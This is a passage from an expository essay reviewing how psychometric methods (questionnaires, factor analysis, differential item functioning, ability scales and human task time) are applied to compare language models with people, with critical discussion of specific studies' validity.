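In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on topics such as empathy, values, mindfulness and thinking style. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, then looked for patterns across the scores. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variation, and 32 of the 45 scores had a correlation with it above 0.5 in absolute value.

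They call this component the "Pinocchio dimension" because models at one end were more willing to say that they had feelings and bodily sensations. When the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less with each other on many such items. Psychology students who did not know the hypothesis then rated 289 of the items. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component, and socially desirable items tended to correlate negatively with it. The link with desirability was stronger. Six ratings together explained only 22.1% of the differences between items.

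Meyer's response bias does not seem to explain this component by itself. Plisiecki and colleagues derived the scores from the models' own patterns of answering, so a tendency to answer high could have affected many of the questionnaires. But that tendency alone would push every item in the same direction, whereas agreement with some items, such as ones about emotional overwhelm, rose along the component and agreement with others, such as ones about loneliness, fell. The models seem to differ in at least one way that depends on what the items say, though none of the 45 questionnaires was written to measure it.

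Two models with the same maker and nearly the same name can evidently answer very differently. On a component that ran from about −10 to 8, GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34. A researcher therefore can't rely on origin alone to judge how independent two models are.

Researchers can also check a questionnaire by comparing its scores with behaviour. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared how models ranked on tests of sexism, racism and morality with how they ranked on related tasks. They concluded that the tests do not transfer to models.

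### One model playing many people

Some researchers want models to imitate human respondents, for instance to try out a new test cheaply. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) collected 1,250 sets of answers per model by varying a short biography and the instructions. Such imitation doesn't require the model to have traits of its own. A good novelist could fill in a questionnaire for each of a hundred characters, and the answers might well show five factors, because she knows how people's traits go together.

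Simulated answers sometimes resemble human ones. *PhDGPT* (2024) describes simulated students and professors answering a 42-item questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress. The items formed four groups in the answers of the simulated students and simulated female professors, as they did in people's answers, and the groupings were somewhat similar. The items formed only three groups in the answers of the simulated male professors.

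Simulation has also worked fairly well on educational tests. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, found that item parameters estimated from GPT-3.5's answers correlated above 0.8 with those from students. Each model's ability varied too little from run to run for it to substitute well for a class, but a mixture of six models came closer to the range of ability among college students.

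A correlation of 0.8 between question difficulties for models and for students helps predict which questions will be hard, but it does not establish invariance. The difficulties could correlate perfectly even if every question were much easier for models than for students of the same ability. A few questions could also work very differently for models and students without lowering the correlation much.

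*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares answers from real and simulated people on a scale about using PCs. Real people chose the lowest answer 21.5% of the time, and simulated people chose it 0.18% of the time. About one in seven real respondents gave the lowest answer to every item, but no simulated respondent did. A developer who relied on the simulation would have added only harder items, though the real people also needed easier ones. The two sets of answers still identified mostly the same individual items as needing review.

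#### Too much agreement between items

Simulated respondents also tend to be too consistent. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, and its follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), both found this. In the follow-up, the average correlation between items was typically 0.36 for ordinary language models and 0.22 for 263 people. Cronbach's α was 0.88 for the models and 0.81 for a group of 100 people, so by that measure the questionnaires seemed to work better on the simulations. A likely reason is that models play people as types. For example, a model told to play an introvert will probably answer that it doesn't like karaoke, though a real introvert may love it.

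To compare factor structures, researchers often use *Tucker's φ*, a similarity index for two sets of loadings:

φ = Σλμ / √(Σλ² × Σμ²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient, φ = Σλμ / √(Σλ² Σμ²), compares the items' factor loadings in people (λ) with those in models (μ), summing over the items. By convention, 0.85 to 0.94 is a fair match and 0.95 or more means the factors are the same. But when all the loadings are positive, φ tends to be high even if their pattern differs. Suppose three items load 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in people, and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in a model. The item that reflects the trait best in people reflects it worst in the model, and φ is still 0.86.

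*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that random factor solutions could exceed a φ of 0.85 on a questionnaire with 17 items and three factors. A model may therefore pass the usual threshold by chance. Researchers can check for this by calculating how high φ goes with random solutions for that questionnaire and sample size, or by measuring φ in a sample of people. In the follow-up audit, φ was 0.82 for the median language model and 0.97 for a group of 100 people, so a small sample doesn't explain the models' lower score.

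### A general factor of ability

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this with a *general factor*, often called *g*, and disagree about what causes it. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac looked for a general factor in the scores of 591 language models on twelve tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. The scores all correlated positively, and they found a strong general factor. Larger models scored higher on it, but the gains shrank as size increased. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects something like intelligence or only achievement, meaning how much the models had been taught.

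The general factor could easily come from the range of models in the sample. Language models vary widely in size and in the amount of text they were trained on, and increasing either improves scores on nearly every test. Similarly, children's reading scores and shoe sizes rise together because both increase with age. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues raise this objection to claims that benchmarks measure machine intelligence, arguing that the common factor may just be the computing power used in training.

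Researchers could compare models trained with the same amount of computing. If the models that were better at arithmetic were also better at reading, something besides scale would have to explain the correlation. Researchers could also train one of two identical models on a single subject and see whether its other scores rise, an experiment that psychologists can only approximate with children. If a model trained on law improved only at law, it would have gained achievement in that subject rather than general ability.

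Other analyses find several factors. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) describes three in models' answers to questions from six benchmarks. Most of the questions that loaded strongly on a given factor came from the same benchmark. School mathematics problems dominated one factor, which the paper calls quantitative reasoning, and questions about common misconceptions dominated another. This result is compatible with Ilić and Gignac's, because the statistical rotation used here tends to divide a general factor among more specific ones. The result could also reflect method bias. The mathematics problems usually require the model to write out an answer, while the other five benchmarks mostly ask it to choose from given options, so the mathematics factor may partly be a factor for writing answers out.

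Total scores are also hard to compare when models have trained on different subjects. MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so an improvement of 20 percentage points adds about 353 right answers in law but only about 61 in chemistry. Two models with the same total can therefore know quite different things, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues conclude that researchers can't assume invariance even between language models. The total is still a fair record of how many of these questions each model got right.

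### Questions that are harder for one group

In models, differential item functioning is easier to study than a full factor structure, because a researcher can compare the items one by one. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) used it to check translated tests. The study gave 102 models the same 250 arithmetic word problems in English and ten other languages. The anchors were the quarter of the problems whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages.

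On average, 48.3% of the remaining problems were significantly easier or harder than in English. This share ranged from 34% to 63% and was highest in Swahili and Telugu. The average shift was 1.14 on the scale of the logistic formula, enough to lower a model's chance of a right answer from 50% to 24%. On a translated version of MMLU, 31.8% of questions shifted significantly in difficulty.

These percentages are probably too high. The significance test assumes the models are independent, so if many share ancestors, some quirks of a few families will show up as differences between languages. Random errors also inflate the average shift, because it ignores direction and the errors can't cancel out. Dhar and colleagues checked that two halves of their sample gave similar estimates within each language, but related models could have ended up in both halves.

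The same models took every version of the test, so differences between groups of test-takers cannot explain the shifts. Most studies of translated tests lack this advantage. When Swedish and American pupils take two versions of a test, for example, both the pupils and the language differ. Here, either the translation changed the problem, or the models handle certain words and phrases worse in that language. A bilingual reader could often tell which by looking at the flagged problems. The models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may have less trouble with Swahili.

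#### Students and chatbots on a chemistry test

Dhar and colleagues compared models only with themselves. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compared six chatbots with 931 students on a 22-question high school chemistry test. They ran each chatbot 20 times and pooled the results. Average scores were similar, at about 71% for students and 76% for chatbots, but the two groups often got different questions right.

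| Question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 78% | 37% |
| 16 | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |

The Mantel–Haenszel procedure flagged 17 of the 22 questions. Logistic regression, with a stricter requirement for effect size, flagged ten. To see how often the methods raised false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues repeated the analysis 50 times with random groups of students in place of the chatbots. This is a sensible control for ordinary chance, but it doesn't account for the fact that the 120 chatbot results came from only six systems, whereas each student result came from a different person. The 24% on question 22 is roughly what we would see if four or five of the six systems always got it wrong. That would be good evidence about those systems, but so few are a poor basis for a claim about chatbots in general.

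The number of flagged questions also undermines the matching. If 17 of the 22 questions work differently for students and chatbots, the scores used to match them come mostly from those questions. Five questions remain as possible anchors, but both groups answered three of them correctly more than 90% of the time, so those three could hardly distinguish a strong test-taker from an average one. The similar totals are therefore weak evidence that the students and chatbots were equally good at chemistry.

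## Comparing minds without giving them the same test

When students and chatbots took the same chemistry test, hardly any questions worked alike for both groups. Some researchers avoid this problem by not relying on shared questions. They write new tests for AI models, study how a model's abilities relate to one another, or rate what each task requires. Others put people and machines in the same virtual arena, or use how long tasks take people as a scale. Researchers using any of these methods still have to assume that something means the same for people and machines.

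### Tests made for AI models

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue in *Position* that reading a model's score on a human test as a human trait is an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing the model is. In their example, a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose a test's items by trying them on people from the population they want to test. A language model does not belong to that population, so its score may not mean what a person's would.

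They add that many studies of models' "personality" could hardly have produced a negative result. In one human sample, average scores on the Big Five traits lay between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale. A model that answers 4 to every item scores 4 on ordinary items and, after reversal, 2 on reverse-keyed ones. With equal numbers of each, it averages 3, which falls within that human range regardless of what the items are about.

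Sühr, Dorner and colleagues want tests built around traits on which models differ from one another. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) propose several, including calibration and resistance to suggestion. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. A model that resists suggestion keeps its correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one. Another candidate is the willingness to claim feelings and bodily sensations, which Plisiecki and colleagues found by looking at how models' answers differed.

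Researchers who write new tests still have to decide who the test-takers are. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how to keep a test valid when developers replace models so quickly. Researchers can train two models on the same material before a test to make their knowledge more alike, which psychologists cannot do with people. But a test designed and checked only on models cannot show how a model compares with a person.

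In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) argue for comparing cognition across different kinds of systems. They start from what they call the cognition thesis, that very different systems can have cognition if their parts are arranged in the right way. If this is true, it is not a category mistake to ask whether a model has a given capacity, and researchers can investigate the question with experiments.

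The example of the robot's pulse is a good warning about instruments but a weaker argument about constructs. We know the arm has no pulse because we know what a pulse is and how the arm works. An octopus has three hearts, and a chest strap made for runners probably wouldn't give a sensible reading on one. A biologist could still build a different sensor and compare the octopus's heart rate with ours.

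Sühr, Dorner and colleagues accept that some constructs may apply to both people and models, so the two sides mostly disagree about who has the burden of proof. The stricter rule seems right for personality, since psychologists define it by differences in how people think, feel and behave. The rule is less convincing for transitive inference, which we can define without mentioning people.

### A network of expected relations

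A researcher who claims that a model "reasons" has to explain what would justify the word. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends Cronbach and Meehl's networks of predicted relations. He thinks Borsboom's causal account is too demanding for now, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, and studies of models' internal workings have mostly explained narrow skills, such as addition.

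His method starts with a theory of how abilities relate. He suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human abilities in which reasoning is a broad ability made up of narrower tasks. One such task is to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The researcher then writes a test for each task and checks that its results agree with those of other tests of the same task.

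The next step is to combine the task scores into a reasoning score and compare it with other scores across many models. Reasoning should correlate with working memory, as it does in people, but not with emotional intelligence. If the correlations don't match these predictions, either the tests or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because AI researchers are only beginning to develop careful ways of validating them.

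The prediction about emotional intelligence could easily fail for an unrelated reason. Suppose models' reasoning and emotional-intelligence scores each correlate 0.8 with the computing power used in training, and are otherwise unrelated. The two scores will then correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other, even if both tests are good. Ilić and Gignac found that all twelve of their tests correlated positively, which suggests that this is a real risk.

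The prediction about working memory is hard to check with the models that Wang and colleagues tested. Those models were nearly perfect on every memory task, so their scores varied too little to correlate with hardly anything else. The n-back and digit-span results also cast doubt on whether the text versions measure how much a model can hold in memory. If a reasoning test didn't correlate with these memory scores, that would therefore be weak evidence against it. Freiesleben points out that it is much easier to give many tests to a model than to a person, but more tests help only if they measure what they are meant to measure.

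If the same network fitted people and models, that could justify using the same word for both, but showing which of them reasons better would take further evidence. Correlations can match even when something other than the capacity being tested, such as practice with pencils in Serpell's drawing test, raises one group's average.

### Universal tests

Stephen Hawking could not have taken most intelligence tests in the usual way, because he could barely move and had lost his voice. A tester could have let him answer through his speech equipment without changing the questions. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) extends this idea to a *universal test*. Every test-taker gets the same task, and the tester changes only the interface, which is how the test-taker receives the task and responds. A fair interface neither adds nor hides information about the task.

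They want to define the task mathematically, so that its difficulty does not depend on how any group scores. For example, one series is harder than another if producing it takes a longer program or more computation. IQ tests have no such mathematical basis, and a small program that Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003 did fairly well on many of them.

In an early prototype, people and simple learning algorithms did the same exercises, and the people did not clearly do better. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly. They were probably right, but they could conclude this only because they already believed that people were more intelligent. The mathematical definition had not been enough to make the test valid.

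The rule about interfaces also leaves out how the format of information affects difficulty. The number 8765432 contains the same information whether a program splits it into chunks from the left or from the right, but only one of these makes addition easy for a language model. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recognise that translating a task can require extra computation. They propose adapting the test to each subject and, in the more universal versions, taking the subject's best result across different configurations. This keeps a bad interface from lowering the subject's score, but the tester must check that the best interface isn't doing part of the task.

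### Rating what a question demands

Hernández-Orallo later worked on a more practical method that uses existing test questions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, call it ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". They wrote 18 scales, each from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover capacities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale.

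To estimate a model's logical reasoning, the method uses only questions on which no other demand is higher than the logical one. Suppose three questions have these ratings:

| Question | Logic | Quantity | Natural science | Does it count towards logic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | Yes, at level 3 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 0 | No, because quantity is higher |
| C | 4 | 2 | 4 | Yes, at level 4 |

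A model that fails question B may have had trouble with the numbers, so B is poor evidence about its logic. Suppose the model gets 97% of the remaining questions right at level 1, 91% at level 2, 74% at level 3, 44% at level 4 and 17% at level 5. A smooth curve through these results crosses 50% at about level 3.8, which is taken as the model's logic ability. The researcher repeats this for the other scales to get a profile. If a new question demands level 2 logic but level 5 science, and the model's science ability is only 3, the researcher can predict from the profile that the model will probably fail and that the science is the likely reason.

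This estimate has two advantages over an average score. Adding hundreds of level 5 questions would lower the model's average but leave its curve in about the same place. The estimate also uses only the model's own answers, so researchers don't need a representative sample of models, which nobody knows how to draw.

#### How well the ratings predict

For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict which questions the model would get right, using the ratings and a number for how hard each question was to answer correctly by guessing. For comparison, they fine-tuned a Llama model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions.

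They scored the predictions with a measure called AUROC. Take one question the model got right and one it got wrong. AUROC is the chance that the program gave the first a higher probability of success, so guessing scores 0.5. These averages give more weight to the more accurate models:

| What was new to the program | From the ratings | From the question text |
|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 0.84 | 0.84 |
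| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings did best on unfamiliar kinds of question, where prediction is hardest and most useful. They were less helpful for models that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on new questions to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) has since used the same ratings to estimate, before a model answers, how likely it is to be wrong.

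The scales could predict well even if some did not measure the abilities they are named after. Six of them predicted nearly as well as the full set, so the 18 scales may not measure 18 separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues also found that models trained to reason at length did better on questions about other minds, but that result is based on only about 300 questions.

The highest ability estimates are uncertain too. The battery had few questions at level 5, and the best models still got many of those right, so their curves fall to 50% only beyond the data. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues assumed that every model would fail completely at level 20 and gave this assumption half of the total weight, so any ability estimate above 5 depends partly on it.

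#### Who sets the ratings

The researchers wrote the scales and GPT-4o applied them. Five members of the team checked a sample of 900 ratings, with three people rating each question. Agreement among them averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. After they discussed their larger differences, agreement between their settled ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86. This shows that GPT-4o applied the scales much as people did, but both could have made the same mistake about what makes a question hard.

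GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models, and its performance was the easiest to predict. Its ratings may partly reflect what is difficult for that model in particular. This effect is probably small, because the largest Llama model's performance was almost as predictable.

Interpreting the levels is harder. Zhou and colleagues intended about one person in ten to be able to answer a level 2 question, one in a hundred a level 3 question, and one in a thousand a level 4 question. They based this on education statistics and extended it to all the scales as a rule of thumb. But the levels do not seem to match how many people succeed, at least on the scale for modelling other minds. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a standard false-belief story might be level 4 on that scale, and most children over six can solve one.

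Researchers could use ADeLe to compare people with models by giving them different questions with the same ratings. This assumes that a level 3 demand is equally hard for both, which is measurement invariance again, applied to the ratings instead of the questions. The assumption could fail for the sums that a tokenizer splits from the left, because a rater who thinks about carrying and adding would not notice what makes them hard for a model. Researchers could check the assumption by giving people and models the same sample of rated questions and comparing how quickly success falls as the ratings rise.

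### One arena for children and machines

The Animal-AI project turns laboratory tests for animals into a simple video game. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a walled arena in which the player is a ball that can roll forwards and backwards and turn. The player looks for coloured spheres that stand for food, among ramps, tunnels, transparent walls and boxes it can push. An artificial agent sees the arena as a grid of pixels and learns from the points it wins or loses.

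Animal psychologists can usually assume that a rat can move about and wants food, but an artificial agent may have to learn even to walk round a wall. Beyret and colleagues therefore let developers train their agents in a playground with the same objects as the tests, but kept the 300 tests secret until a competition in 2019. An agent could learn what a ramp does without practising the puzzle that required one.

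Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, gave 40 of the tests to 52 children aged six to ten and compared them with 30 agents from the competition. The children averaged 0.61 out of 1 and the agents 0.34. The two groups did about equally well at finding food in the open and choosing the better reward. The children did better at the other eight kinds of task, including going round barriers and remembering where food had rolled out of sight. Both groups did badly on tasks that required tools.

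Some of the agents' failures suggest that they had learned shortcuts. They did much worse on a simple navigation task when the walls and floor were an unfamiliar colour. This is good evidence that they lacked a robust ability to find food, though they may have had trouble recognising the scene, as a marmoset that cannot tell red from green would.

The two best agents, called ironbar and Trrrrr, show how little a total can reveal. Here is how they ranked among the children, where the 22nd percentile means doing better than about 22% of them:

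| Tasks | ironbar | Trrrrr |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 22nd | 22nd |
| Finding food in the open | 97th | 46th |
| Familiar tasks with new colours | 1st | 18th |
| Keeping track of hidden food | 25th | 0th |

Each row except the first contains only four tasks, so the ranks are rough. But averaging the whole battery would have made two quite different agents look the same.

Even in a shared arena, the two sides did not take exactly the same test. The children had twice as long for each task because of differences in reaction time and in how well they could see the game. They also started with years of experience of walls and falling objects. Age made no clear difference to their scores, but the children fell into two loose groups linked to how often they played games with a joystick. The game apparently added an auxiliary demand that the original tests, with real boxes and tunnels, did not have.

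The sample may also have favoured the children. Of the 107 children with any data, 59 finished all the tasks, and Voudouris and colleagues dropped seven of those for failing the easiest tasks. They applied the same rule to the agents. The study therefore compared children and agents that could already play, which is reasonable for a study of problem-solving but does not show how children in general would do.

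The agents were from 2019, so these scores don't show how well today's AI would do. The arena is still useful, and in *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and Cheke (2023) tested newer agents on 900 tasks in an updated version. The 2022 team also hoped to let animals play, using joysticks or touchscreens. Until animals do, comparing an agent in the game with a crow in a laboratory means assuming that a picture of a tunnel poses the same problem as a real tunnel.

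### Human time as a yardstick

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. This scale requires neither a theory of abilities nor ratings of them.

A horizon of ten hours, like an ability in ADeLe, is the point on a scale where success falls to 50%. The scale here is how long tasks take a person. The model may finish them much faster, and it can't necessarily do everything a person can do in ten hours.

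This scale can predict a model's success even if different things are hard for people and models. Suppose each minute of a person's work corresponds to one step, and a model gets each step right 99% of the time but never corrects its mistakes. It will succeed at a 69-step task about half the time, because 0.99^69 ≈ 0.50. The person may be slow because she has to type and look things up, while the model may fail because it loses track of a file. Longer tasks have more steps for both, so human time predicts the model's failures even though it doesn't cause them. On the same assumptions, a ten-hour horizon would require an error rate of about one step in 870.

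If an exercise contains ten easy sums and counts as right only when all ten are right, a model that gets 90% of single sums right will pass about 35% of the time, even though the arithmetic is no harder. Zhou and colleagues treat this effect as a nuisance, so ADeLe has a separate scale for length, based on the time a competent person would need. The accumulated mistakes matter when deciding whether to give a model a day's programming, but they should not affect a measure of how well it can add.

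Researchers can test the assumption in the 69-step example that mistakes accumulate at a steady rate. If it holds, a model that completes tasks of one length half the time should complete tasks twice as long 25% of the time and tasks half as long 71% of the time. If success falls more slowly, the model may be correcting some of its mistakes, or the long tasks may contain easier steps. Either would count against this explanation of the scale, though the time humans take could still be a good predictor of the model's success.

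The scale would fail if the time a task takes people were a poor predictor of whether a model completes it. Among tasks that take people an hour, a model might nearly always succeed at some kinds and nearly always fail at others. A single horizon would then mostly reflect which kinds the tester had included. Researchers can check for this by estimating the horizon on some kinds of task and using it to predict success on the rest. For example, a horizon estimated from software tasks might be far too long for tasks that depend on reading pictures. Researchers would then need to estimate a separate horizon for each kind of work.

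Changing the set of tasks raises a similar problem. As models improve, testers need longer and harder tasks, and they relate the new set to the old one by how long the tasks take people. This works only if old and new tasks that take people an hour are about equally hard for a given model. Testing the same models on both sets would show whether they are.

The choice of people also affects the horizons. A programmer who wrote a piece of software may need ten minutes to fix a fault that takes an equally skilled stranger two hours. If strangers took twelve times as long on every task, every horizon would be twelve times longer and the models would keep their order. But knowing the software saves much more time on some tasks than on others, so changing the people could change which tasks count as long.

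An experiment could also separate human time from the work a model has to do. If people had to type with one hand, the task would take them longer but would stay the same for the model. The model's success rate would not change, but its horizon on those tasks would go up. Human time is therefore useful for predicting a model's success when people work under ordinary conditions, but predicts it poorly when something slows people down without affecting the model.
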